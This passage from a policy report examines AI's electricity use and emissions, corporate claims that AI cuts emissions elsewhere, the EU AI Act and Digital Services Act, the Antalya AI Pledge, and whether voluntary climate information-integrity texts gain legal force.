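Google's data centres used 11.8 TWh more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, according to New Project Media's *Google's global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year*. That increase is about 13 times the electricity used for the ten billion daily prompts. Even if the average prompt uses much more electricity than the median one, the prompts account for very little of the growth. The rest must come from a mix of training, AI summaries in search results, images, video, cloud customers' own AI systems, and older services such as YouTube. Google does not publish the breakdown.

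A small figure per prompt and a fast-growing total can therefore both be correct. If the energy per prompt halves while the number of prompts triples, the total electricity used for prompts still rises by half. Lower costs per answer also encourage developers to add AI where users haven't asked for it, which increases the number of answers even if the number of users stays the same.

Reported changes in Google's emissions depend on which emissions are counted. Brandt reported that Google's operational emissions fell by 2% in 2025, although its electricity demand rose by 37%. Holmberg (2026), in *Google, Amazon emissions rise sharply, driven by AI boom*, reported that Google's emissions rose by 16%. The 2% fall covers Google's own operations after clean-energy purchases. The 16% rise also includes the supply chain, where emissions grew by a quarter, largely because of new AI equipment from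 countries with dirtier grids. The 16% figure is therefore the better measure of the AI boom's effect on the atmosphere.

### Agents, reasoning and video

A short text answer is the best-measured thing that AI does, and nearly the least demanding. Bahi's reference values rise steeply for other tasks.

| Task | Energy (Wh) |
|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 |
| One image | 1.2 |
| Question about a long document | 2.9 |
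| Answer from a model that reasons first | 4.7 |
| Short video clip | 124 |
| One task delegated to a coding agent | 150 |
| One session with a coding agent | 321 |

An AI agent uses more energy than a chatbot because it works in a loop, calling the model at every step. To fix a bug, for example, it reads some files, makes a change, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that coding agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens per task as a conversation of several turns. In the experiments in *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026), agents with more complex set-ups generally used more energy.

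The token counts overstate how much energy agents use. At each step the model receives the whole history of the job again, but the servers can store their earlier calculations and process only what is new. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) cites data from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in which the median request contained 68,000 tokens. The servers had already processed about 63,000 of them, leaving 5,000 new ones, roughly five to seven times as many as in a typical chat prompt. The stored tokens still take some energy because the model has to read them, and one task can involve dozens of requests.

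All the larger values are uncertain. No developer has published a measured figure for an agent task, and analysts derived the agent figures from their own usage logs and assumptions about the energy per token. Nine of the ten estimates behind the reasoning value come from one modelling study. Published estimates for a reasoning answer range from 1.1 to 34 Wh. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) quotes 33.8 Wh for a long prompt to GPT-5 with a high reasoning setting, about 100 times Altman's figure for an average query.

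If one in a hundred of the ten billion daily prompts became a coding task using roughly 150 Wh, the yearly total would rise from 0.88 TWh to 6.3 TWh. The median prompt would still use 0.24 Wh, so a company could truthfully keep publishing that figure while its electricity use for AI grew sevenfold.

### How much electricity data centres use

Global estimates of data centres' electricity use start from server shipments and known buildings. Bahi gathers the main ones. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated that data centres used 415 TWh in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projected 945 TWh for 2030. The research firm Gartner expects 565 TWh in 2026, up from 447 TWh in 2025, and more than 1,200 TWh by 2030. The two projections for 2030 differ by at least 255 TWh, six times what Google's data centres used last year.

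The uncertainty is similar in the United States. Data centres there used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity, and a government-backed study projected that they would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028, or 6.7 to 12%. These are national averages, and the effect on a particular grid can be much greater because companies build data centres close together.

AI accounts for only part of data centres' electricity demand. The IEA attributed about 15% of it to AI but warned that this figure was very uncertain. De Vries-Gao (Alex de Vries) estimated 11 to 20% for 2024. Gartner expects servers designed for AI to use 31% of data centres' electricity in 2026, or about 175 TWh. If these estimates are roughly right, AI's share has grown quickly, though the researchers did not all count the same machines.

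A Harvard study, reported by Borenstein and McDermott (2026) in the Associated Press article *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution* on 16 November, during COP31, shows how hard it is to estimate data centre emissions from outside the industry. The researchers combined available data with modelling and estimated that 403 of the largest US data centres used 82 TWh and caused 25.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions from May 2024 to April 2025, two to three times as much as earlier studies had found. According to Focal News' *Harvard-led study finds largest U.S. data centers emit as much carbon* (2026), the industry is so secretive that the researchers had to work out the sites' locations from satellite images.

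An earlier draft of the study, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026), put the emissions of 403 centres over the same period much higher, at more than 52 million tonnes. It also estimated that each kilowatt-hour the centres used caused 52% more carbon dioxide than the US average of 369 grams. The published totals work out at about 313 grams per kilowatt-hour, which is below that average. Drafts often change before publication, and outside experts told the Associated Press that the final results were realistic. But a careful team's estimate halved between versions, and the companies could resolve most of the uncertainty by disclosing their electricity bills.

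The study covers all the work in those buildings, not only AI, and the period it covers ended before much of the recent growth. Comparisons in the coverage are also inconsistent. The emissions were close to Denmark's, as the Associated Press wrote, but Francesca Dominici, the senior author, also compared them to Michigan's, which are several times as large.

### The AI Climate Hoax

Companies often answer concerns about these emissions by saying that AI will cut emissions elsewhere. In *The AI Climate Hoax* (2026), independent energy analyst Ketan Joshi examined the evidence given for this claim. Joshi reviewed eight prominent sources, including company reports from Google and Microsoft and two chapters of the IEA's *Energy and AI*, and extracted 154 statements that some use of AI reduces emissions. Joshi then recorded what type of AI each statement concerned and what evidence it cited.

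Published academic papers supported 26% of the claims, and 36% had no evidence. Most of the others relied on corporate publications. For example, the IEA cited a cost-estimating company's website for the claim that AI can avoid up to half of the waste in building materials, and Joshi found no primary evidence there.

More importantly, Joshi classed 150 of the claims as concerning "traditional" AI, such as software that forecasts wind power or spots regrowing vegetation in satellite pictures. Only four concerned general chatbots and similar tools, all from a 2023 Microsoft document. Joshi found no consumer chatbot that had produced a substantial, verifiable cut in emissions. Yet in scenarios from the engineering company Schneider Electric, generative AI (the kind that produces text, images and video) uses 6 to 14 times as much energy in 2030 as traditional AI. Joshi calls it greenwashing to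 use the benefits of one technology to excuse the emissions of another.

The analysis has its own weaknesses. Joshi counted a claim as traditional if its type was unclear, or if it involved a language model with a narrow purpose, such as a chatbot trained only on IPCC reports. Both choices raise the 97% figure. Joshi also gave every claim the same weight, whether it concerned one cruise line's fuel or the power grid. Joshi finished collecting claims in October 2025, so the results don't cover newer models.

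The campaign groups behind the report claimed more than its evidence supports. The headline of CAAD's page, *36% of claims that AI benefits the climate did not cite any evidence*, is accurate, but the text calls 74% of the claims "unproven", meaning that they did not cite a published academic paper. A company could have good meter readings without a paper, and a claim with a citation could still be wrong. Google defended its methods as scientific, Microsoft declined to comment and the IEA did not respond, according to *Report questions Big Tech claims that AI can help fight climate change* in the National Herald, an Indian newspaper.

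Joshi's best evidence comes from tracing individual claims to their source. Google's representatives had repeatedly said that AI could cut global emissions by 5 to 10% by 2030. The figure came from a 2021 blog post by the consulting firm BCG, which had extrapolated it from its experience with clients. Google also credited its solar mapping tool with helping its partners avoid 6 million tonnes of emissions in 2024. That was the full benefit of the solar panels involved, though people would presumably have installed many of them anyway.

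Brandt's 2026 report contains a bigger claim of this kind, that nine Google products enabled others to cut emissions by 41 million tonnes in 2025, "roughly three times Google's own emissions". The comparison leaves out some of Google's supply-chain emissions. The ratio falls to about 2.2 when all the emissions Ernst & Young reviewed are counted, and to 1.3 with local-grid accounting. The nine products include smart thermostats, route planning and self-driving cars, but no chatbot, which supports Joshi's main point.

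### The best case for savings

De Vries-Gao estimated that AI emitted between 33 and 80 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, while the world emits about 38 billion tonnes from fossil fuels. If AI reduced emissions in the rest of the economy by about 0.2%, it would offset its own. Better control of power grids, factories and heating could plausibly achieve this, and Joshi accepts that some of the examples are based on measured reductions.

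In 2025, the IEA calculated that energy-related emissions could be about 1.4 billion tonnes lower in 2035 if companies everywhere adopted existing AI applications. It expected data centres to emit 300 to 500 million tonnes that year. The economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues estimated larger savings of 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year from power, food and road transport. Former US Vice-President Al Gore relied on Stern's work in an interview with the Associated Press at the time of COP31. He predicted a 6 to 9% cut in emissions by 2030, but the target year in Stern's paper is 2035.

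These are estimates of what could happen. Joshi left such models out of the count of 154 claims, so the report doesn't refute them, although Joshi strongly dismisses them in its conclusion. The estimates depend on three assumptions, all open to doubt. Companies have to adopt the tools, and the IEA itself saw no momentum that would guarantee this. The savings have to be additional, which those from most of the solar panels in Google's example were not. And people must not respond to the savings by consuming more, as when a cheaper journey leads to more driving. Oil and gas companies also use AI to find and extract more fuel, and a complete estimate would have to subtract the resulting emissions from the savings.

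Even a large net saving would not justify every data centre, because a grid operator can run a forecasting model without anyone building a video generator. A new data centre's emissions should be compared with the savings from the work it will do. Developers could reply that general models increasingly help with research and engineering, and that nobody can predict which discoveries will result. Savings from such discoveries are possible but still only a hope, while the emissions are happening now. The UN climate chief, Simon Stiell, said in Antalya that "claims about future emissions savings cannot excuse rising pollution now".

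### Why companies hold figures back

Confidentiality is the most concrete reason companies give for not disclosing more. Alphabet, for example, cites business confidentiality for combining the emissions from its capital goods (mostly servers and buildings) with those from the use of the products it sells. If Google published Gemini's total electricity use as well as the average per prompt, a rival could divide the total by the average to find out how many prompts Gemini handles.

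This argument supports choosing figures carefully, but it doesn't justify withholding them all. A company could publish its total electricity use for AI a year late, or as a range. Joshi points out that Google has estimated the impact of a single prompt, so it should also be able to produce an approximate total for the company. Google already knows which machines run which models, because its engineers used that information to calculate the 0.24 Wh figure.

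Another reason is that the industry has no agreed way to measure its impact, so a company that counts everything looks worse than one that counts only its chips. Google, for example, gets 0.10 Wh or 0.24 Wh for the same kind of prompt, depending on what it counts. Google and Mistral responded to this problem by publishing their methods and asking others to adopt a common one. Mistral also suggested making two figures mandatory, the impact of training a model and the impact of each use.

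Some in the industry think the concern is exaggerated. Caleb Max, president of the National Artificial Intelligence Association, told the Associated Press that the fears "may be overblown" and that AI will solve the energy problems of data centres. Published data support his first claim for short text answers. Google's figures helped calm the debate about chatbot prompts, which shows the value of disclosure. Nobody can check whether the fears are also overblown for agents and video until a developer publishes the measurements.

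### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models to document each model's "known or estimated energy consumption" (Article 53 and Annex XI). A provider that doesn't know the figure can estimate it from the computing resources used. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before the duty began have until August 2027 to comply.

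The Commission's voluntary code of practice for these models makes the duty more specific with a form for reporting the electricity used in training, in megawatt-hours, and the amount of computation needed to answer a standard request. The same computation takes more electricity on older chips or in a less efficient building, so the second figure does not show how much energy a request uses. The form does not cover carbon, water or land.

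Providers give the documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request, but the public doesn't see it. Companies that build products on a model receive a separate set of documents, which the AI Act doesn't require to cover energy. A bank that puts another company's chatbot on its website therefore has no right under the Act to know how much electricity the model uses. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act defines as systemic risk.

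A separate EU law, the Energy Efficiency Directive, requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy, water use, floor area and share of renewable energy every year. The Commission publishes these figures only as totals and averages, and they don't separate AI from other computing. They also exclude data centres outside the EU, such as those in Virginia or Iowa, that may process European users' requests. The AI Act, however, applies to models trained abroad if the provider offers them in the EU. The Commission could use the documentation it collects under the Act to publish averages across developers, much as it does for data centres, but the Act doesn't require it to.

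## Whether anyone must follow the Priorities

No state or company has a legal duty to follow the Priorities. But EU law already requires some companies to do part of what the co-chairs ask, and voluntary texts have sometimes ended up in law.

### Recommendations, pledges, decisions and laws

| Text | Who agrees to it | What happens if someone ignores it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Its authors | Its authors can complain | The Priorities |
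| Voluntary pledge | Each signatory | Critics can point to a broken promise, and the organisers may expel the signatory | Belém Declaration |
| COP decision | All the Parties, by consensus | Diplomatic pressure, rarely more | Global Mutirão |
| Law | A legislature, on behalf of people and companies who may disagree | Fines or court orders | EU Digital Services Act |

UN News accurately called the Priorities "guidance". Nobody signs them, so a company that ignores them isn't breaking a commitment. The co-chairs can't inspect or punish such a company either, because the Brazilian Presidency designed the Global Initiative as a partnership that works through research funding, advocacy and diplomacy.

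Even most COP decisions are not legally binding. The International Court of Justice said in July 2025 that these decisions can bind states where the treaty provides for it, and can help courts interpret the treaty. But negotiators usually choose softer verbs. The presidency's first draft of the failed Antalya cover decision "encourages" Parties to submit their first progress reports under the Paris Agreement if they have not yet done so. The treaty requires these reports, and most were due by the end of 2024. According to the draft, 163 Parties had submitted new national climate plans by 9 November 2026. It only "urges" the roughly 30 others to submit theirs, which were due in 2025.

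Information integrity would therefore have gained little legal force even if the Parties had kept it in the cover decision and adopted the text. According to Global Issues' *COP31 enters decisive week as climate talks face political test* (2026), they could not agree whether there should be a cover decision. COP decisions are also addressed to states, so the text would have required nothing of AI companies unless a government then passed a law.

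### The Antalya AI Pledge

On 16 November, three days after the launch of the Priorities, the Turkish presidency launched a voluntary pledge with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies. The COP31 Presidency's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* is open to states, cities, companies, investors, researchers and charities. Signatories commit to four actions:

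- powering and building AI infrastructure sustainably
- designing, managing or buying AI responsibly, including reuse and recycling of the hardware
- supporting the assessment and reporting of AI's environmental impacts
- strengthening finance and infrastructure for AI that helps with climate action, especially in developing countries

The pledge leaves signatories a lot of freedom. It describes its objectives as "voluntary and non-prescriptive" and creates no new obligations. Each action comes with examples, but a signatory may choose others. The action on reporting is the closest to the Priorities, yet a company could fulfil it by supporting international work on measurement methods, one of the examples, without publishing any figures about itself.

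States can tick further commitments in an annex. One is to "progressively request" that AI providers disclose data on their energy use and environmental impact. Another is to start a public inventory of the energy use and emissions of all information technology, and to try to include AI later. A government that ticks a commitment indicates its "interest and priorities" but does not promise to carry it out.

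These ticks probably account for many of the commitments the organisers announced. In *Antalya Yapay Zeka Taahhüdü'ne 80 destek beyanı, 271 somut taahhüt*, the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı quoted the industry minister, Mehmet Fatih Kacır, as counting 80 endorsements and 271 "concrete commitments" on the morning of the launch, or between three and four commitments per endorsement on average.

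The pledge invites signatories to take stock of their "collective progress" at every COP until 2030, starting with COP32, but doesn't require any of them to report on its own progress. In its press release, ITU described this as annual tracking that would ensure accountability. That seems too strong, because if the signatories jointly announced that data centres were using more clean power, nobody could tell which of them had done nothing.

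The World Resources Institute (WRI), an environmental research organisation, made a similar criticism before the launch. In *Antalya AI Pledge Must Turn Climate Ambition into Accountability* (2026), WRI's chief data and AI officer, Evan Tachovsky, wrote that the pledge "sets the right direction of travel" but lacks accountability mechanisms, any commitment to consult communities near data centres, and safeguards for water and air quality. WRI wants governments to make companies disclose their energy and water use and pay for their own grid upgrades. On grid upgrades, the pledge offers only the example of "appropriately allocating" the costs, and a company and its neighbours may well disagree about what is appropriate.

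The pledge and the Priorities overlap only on AI's environmental footprint. The main text of the pledge doesn't cover fake disaster videos, advertising, or whether chatbots answer climate questions correctly. The pledge does refer signatories to a method for measuring the footprint, in guidelines ITU published in 2026 for assessing the environmental impact of AI systems. The co-chairs' launch statement includes no method, but the co-chairs do ask companies directly for their figures, which the pledge does not. A government that wanted comparable figures could require companies to disclose them, as the Priorities ask, and to use ITU's method.

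Few governments have signed. *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026), a report by the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24.com, counted 90 endorsements at the launch. Only nine came from countries, all of them small except South Korea. According to Carbon Brief, around 80 countries signed up to an electrification target at the same conference in Antalya, so governments there were evidently willing to sign voluntary texts. China's Alibaba was the only big technology company to endorse the AI pledge. ITU will accept signatures until COP32.

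### How the EU's Digital Services Act works

The Digital Services Act is the law closest to the co-chairs' request for assessments. Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Companies publish their user numbers every six months, and the European Commission designates the services above the threshold.

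Four months after designation, a company must complete its first assessment of the "systemic risks" that its service creates in the EU. The Act groups these risks under four headings:

- illegal content
- fundamental rights, including freedom of expression and information
- civic discourse, elections and public security
- public health, the protection of children, gender-based violence, and people's physical and mental well-being

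The company must then take reasonable and proportionate measures against the risks it finds, such as changing how an algorithm ranks posts. It repeats the assessment at least once a year and before introducing any feature likely to have a critical effect on these risks. An independent auditor checks its work every year. The company publishes the assessment and the audit, without confidential passages, and gives approved researchers access to data. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Alphabet's revenue exceeded $400 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine would be about $24 billion.

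Climate disinformation is not on the Act's list of risks, so whether a company must assess it depends on the harm it could do. A viral video that shows a flooded road as safe is clearly a matter of public security. A search summary that blames the sun for global warming poses no immediate danger, so it would have to count as a risk to civic discourse, and a company could argue that a few wrong answers about the cause of warming don't amount to one. The Act therefore covers climate information better during disasters than in the long argument over causes and policies, where the Global Initiative began.

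The Act suits the Priorities well in another respect, because a systemic risk can arise from the ordinary working of an algorithm. A company therefore has to consider its system's unintended errors as well as manipulation by others. The Act also does not make false statements about the climate illegal or require platforms to delete them.

### Does it reach chatbots?

The Act covers a chatbot that is part of a designated service. In March 2024 the Commission asked eight designated services, including Google Search and Bing, how they were limiting the risks of generative AI, such as false answers. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok's features to its platform, after Grok produced sexualised images of real people. The Commission could also investigate whether X had properly assessed the risks of Grok's climate answers, such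 as the ones it gave to Global Witness's conspiratorial user, if it considered them a risk to civic discourse.

It is less clear how the Act applies to standalone chatbots. The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format", which could include a written answer. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, well over twice the threshold. The Commission said it was considering whether to designate it. A designation limited to search might not cover answers that ChatGPT gives from its training alone. Users would see both kinds of answer in the same window and probably wouldn't know which the company had to assess.

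These duties do not cover smaller chatbots, however poor their answers, or companies that only deploy someone else's chatbot, although the co-chairs address them too.

Enforcement has also been slow. The Commission opened its first formal investigation, into X, in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers. It left its questions about illegal content and manipulation for later. The Commission apparently finds it easier to prove that a database is missing than that a company underestimated a risk to public debate, which it would have to prove in a case about climate misinformation.

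### What other laws already cover

Companies in the EU must already do part of several other things that the co-chairs and the advertising charter's sponsors want.

| Request | Existing EU law | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose energy use | The AI Act requires model developers to document it | The public can't see the documents |
| Disclose carbon, water and land footprints | Very large companies must publish sustainability reports | Separate figures for AI |
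| Show advertisers where their money goes | The Digital Markets Act requires the largest advertising platforms to give advertisers daily data on prices and fees | Smaller intermediaries |
| Verify advertisers | The Digital Services Act requires platforms to show users who paid for an advert | A general duty to check every advertiser's identity |
| Act on greenwashing | Since September 2026, companies may not make vague green claims to consumers without proof | Many political and corporate image campaigns |
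| Disclose fossil fuel clients | None specific to advertising agencies | The whole request |

The greenwashing rules could also apply to AI. They ban claims that a product is climate-neutral if those claims rely on carbon offsets, so a developer could not use offsets to advertise a chatbot to European consumers as "carbon-neutral".

A 2023 California law also covers part of the footprint request. It requires companies that do business in the state and have annual revenue above $1 billion to publish their greenhouse gas emissions, and it would apply to most of the big AI developers. Like the EU's rules on sustainability reports, it doesn't require separate figures for AI. Business groups have challenged the law in court.

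Very few national laws mention information integrity by name. The best example is an AI bill from Brazil, one of the co-chairs. The Senate passed the bill in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house. It lists information integrity among its principles. A court could use that principle to interpret the bill's other articles, but the principle alone would not oblige a developer to test climate answers in Portuguese.

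The other signatories of the Belém Declaration have mostly announced plans, as France and Germany have, or already had rules that serve the same purpose. In July 2024, more than a year before the Declaration, France's broadcasting regulator fined the news channel CNews €20,000 because a guest called human-caused warming a lie and nobody in the studio contradicted him. The rule it enforced does not apply to chatbots.

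In 2024 Canada began requiring companies to back up their environmental claims using internationally recognised methods. In November 2025, the month it signed the Declaration, its government published a budget that proposed to drop the requirement to use those methods and to stop private groups from bringing greenwashing cases to the competition tribunal. The Declaration is voluntary, so neither step broke it.

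The co-chairs want states to change documents like Türkiye's AI plan, which President Erdoğan announced in June. Kacır told delegates that the plan aims for at least one gigawatt of data-centre capacity by 2030, with at least 60% of the electricity from low-carbon sources. His summary also covered energy and water efficiency, disaster management and industrial pilot projects, but not information integrity.

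### The case for texts that bind nobody

Supporters of voluntary texts argue that other people can cite them. A regulator deciding whether a company's risk assessment was "reasonable" needs a benchmark, and a UN document is a respectable one. An investor can ask why a company does not publish the figures that the co-chairs request. According to bdnews24.com, Amazon and similar companies already face pressure from some shareholders over the environmental effects of their data centres. Legislators also like to borrow wording that others have negotiated. For example, the OECD's AI principles are not binding, but the EU closely based its AI Act's definition of an AI system on the OECD's definition.

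Some supporters go much further. Lazzeri (2026), in *The only point of no return we wanted to reach*, wrote from Antalya on 18 November that climate information integrity had become irreversible. The next day, Wrobleski reported, the presidency published a draft cover decision that did not include the phrase "climate information integrity". Lazzeri was referring more to a movement of scientists, journalists, lawyers and activists than to any one text. That movement has grown, but its growth is weak evidence that companies will change what they do.

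### What happened to earlier voluntary codes

The EU's code on disinformation is the best test of the argument because it began as a voluntary text and later gained legal weight. Facebook, Google and Twitter were among the first companies to sign it, in October 2018. Their promises included cutting off advertising money to sites that spread disinformation and giving researchers more data.

The Commission reviewed the code in 2020 and found that companies applied it inconsistently. They had no common definitions or indicators, so nobody could compare results across companies. The Priorities have the same weakness, at least as the co-chairs presented them, and they also have no signatories.

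A stronger version followed in 2022, with 44 commitments and 128 specific measures. Twitter was free to leave, and did so in May 2023. In February 2025 the Commission recognised the code under the Digital Services Act, with effect from July. Companies still choose whether to sign and which commitments to accept, but auditors now check whether designated services keep the commitments they have accepted. If a company refuses to take part without a good explanation, the refusal may also count against it in an investigation.

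So the code did gain some force, but companies reduced their commitments before the change, and auditors can check only the commitments that remain. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that it would not add fact-checks to search results or YouTube videos. Democracy Reporting International, a research group in Berlin, calculated that the large platforms had dropped nearly a third of the measures they signed up to in 2022.

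The process took six years and nine months. At that pace, the Priorities would gain legal weight in August 2033, by which time developers will have replaced today's models many times. The code gained its new status mainly because legislators had left room for such codes in the Digital Services Act, rather than because it had succeeded.

Australia, for example, has no such law. Technology companies adopted a voluntary code on misinformation there in 2021. In November 2023, the industry body that runs the code expelled X after it closed, during a referendum, the channel users had for reporting false information. Expulsion was the heaviest penalty available, and X kept operating in Australia as before. The government then proposed a bill that would have let the regulator enforce such codes, but dropped it in November 2024 because the Senate would not pass it, partly over fears for free speech.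 Less than two years later, Australia endorsed the Belém Declaration, which it could do without a Senate vote.

Judging by the record, voluntary texts can shape a law that a legislature already wants to pass, but they don't seem to create the will to pass it. The Priorities are therefore most likely to matter in the EU, where the Commission could cite them when it tells platforms what a good risk assessment should contain. To be of much use there, they would need the indicators that the first EU code lacked.

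### The case against relying on them

Many campaigners don't want to rely on voluntary action either. In an open letter during COP30, CAAD (2025) demanded "independently verifiable measures" from platforms, media and advertisers, and called on governments to legislate and regulate. A voluntary text can delay a law, because companies can ask legislators to wait and see whether it works. The EU waited more than two years after the first code before proposing the Digital Services Act. In that time legislators also learned what companies would not do voluntarily, so it is hard to say whether the code delayed the law or improved it.

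The biggest obstacle is the United States, home to most of the leading AI developers. President Trump's administration opposes robust regulation of AI, mainly arguing that it would slow American companies in their race with China. In September 2026, technology executives signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on AI safeguards. Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* quotes Trump as calling it "morally binding" and saying that the companies are "going to police themselves". The accord is not legally enforceable, though it allows for its measures to become law later.

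Even this agreement includes external audits and oversight by company boards, according to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The co-chairs' launch statement does not call for external audits. Elon Musk described the agreement as companies "grading each other's homework", which he considered better than each company grading its own. A company does the latter when it publishes its own assessment of its chatbot's climate answers without an auditor.

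The US government has also left, or is leaving, the institutions behind the Priorities. It stayed away from the UN climate talks in 2025 and 2026. In January 2026 Trump ordered the US to withdraw from the climate convention and the IPCC. The US withdrawal from UNESCO, which co-chairs the Global Initiative and runs its fund, takes effect at the end of December 2026. Until a later government reverses these decisions, American officials are very unlikely to include information integrity in an AI strategy because the UN asked them to.

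The US government has also tried to discourage enforcement abroad. Less than three weeks after the Commission fined X, the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans whom it accused of pressing American platforms to censor Americans. They included Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had overseen the Digital Services Act, and Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the group that counted false posts about extreme weather. Anyone who cites the Priorities against an American company risks a similar ban.

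American opposition does not exempt American companies from European law. Google, Meta and X must file their risk assessments for as long as they serve enough Europeans to fall under the law, and they are unlikely to give up such a large market. But if no other government demands the changes a company makes after a European audit, the company can limit them to the EU, and Swahili speakers in Kenya, for example, would gain nothing.

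### What AI companies have said

No AI company appears to have responded publicly to the Priorities, and neither UN News nor IANS quotes one. The closest evidence is how companies reacted to the Antalya AI Pledge. Bdnews24.com reports that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia did not reply to requests for comment on the pledge. Amazon declined to comment but mentioned its new target of cutting the carbon emissions per kilowatt-hour of its electricity by 65% between 2019 and 2030. It could meet that target and still emit more in total if it tripled its electricity use.

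A general dislike of voluntary texts does not explain the companies' silence. A week before the Antalya pledge was launched, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed a declaration on AI safety and security with the leaders of six countries, including Canada and France, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*. Some companies may worry about annoying the US government, or about lawsuits if they miss a public environmental target. Others may have more to lose from electricity figures than from a statement in favour of safety. If a pledge that creates no obligations attracted only one big technology company, the co-chairs can't expect many volunteers for the Priorities, which ask for more.
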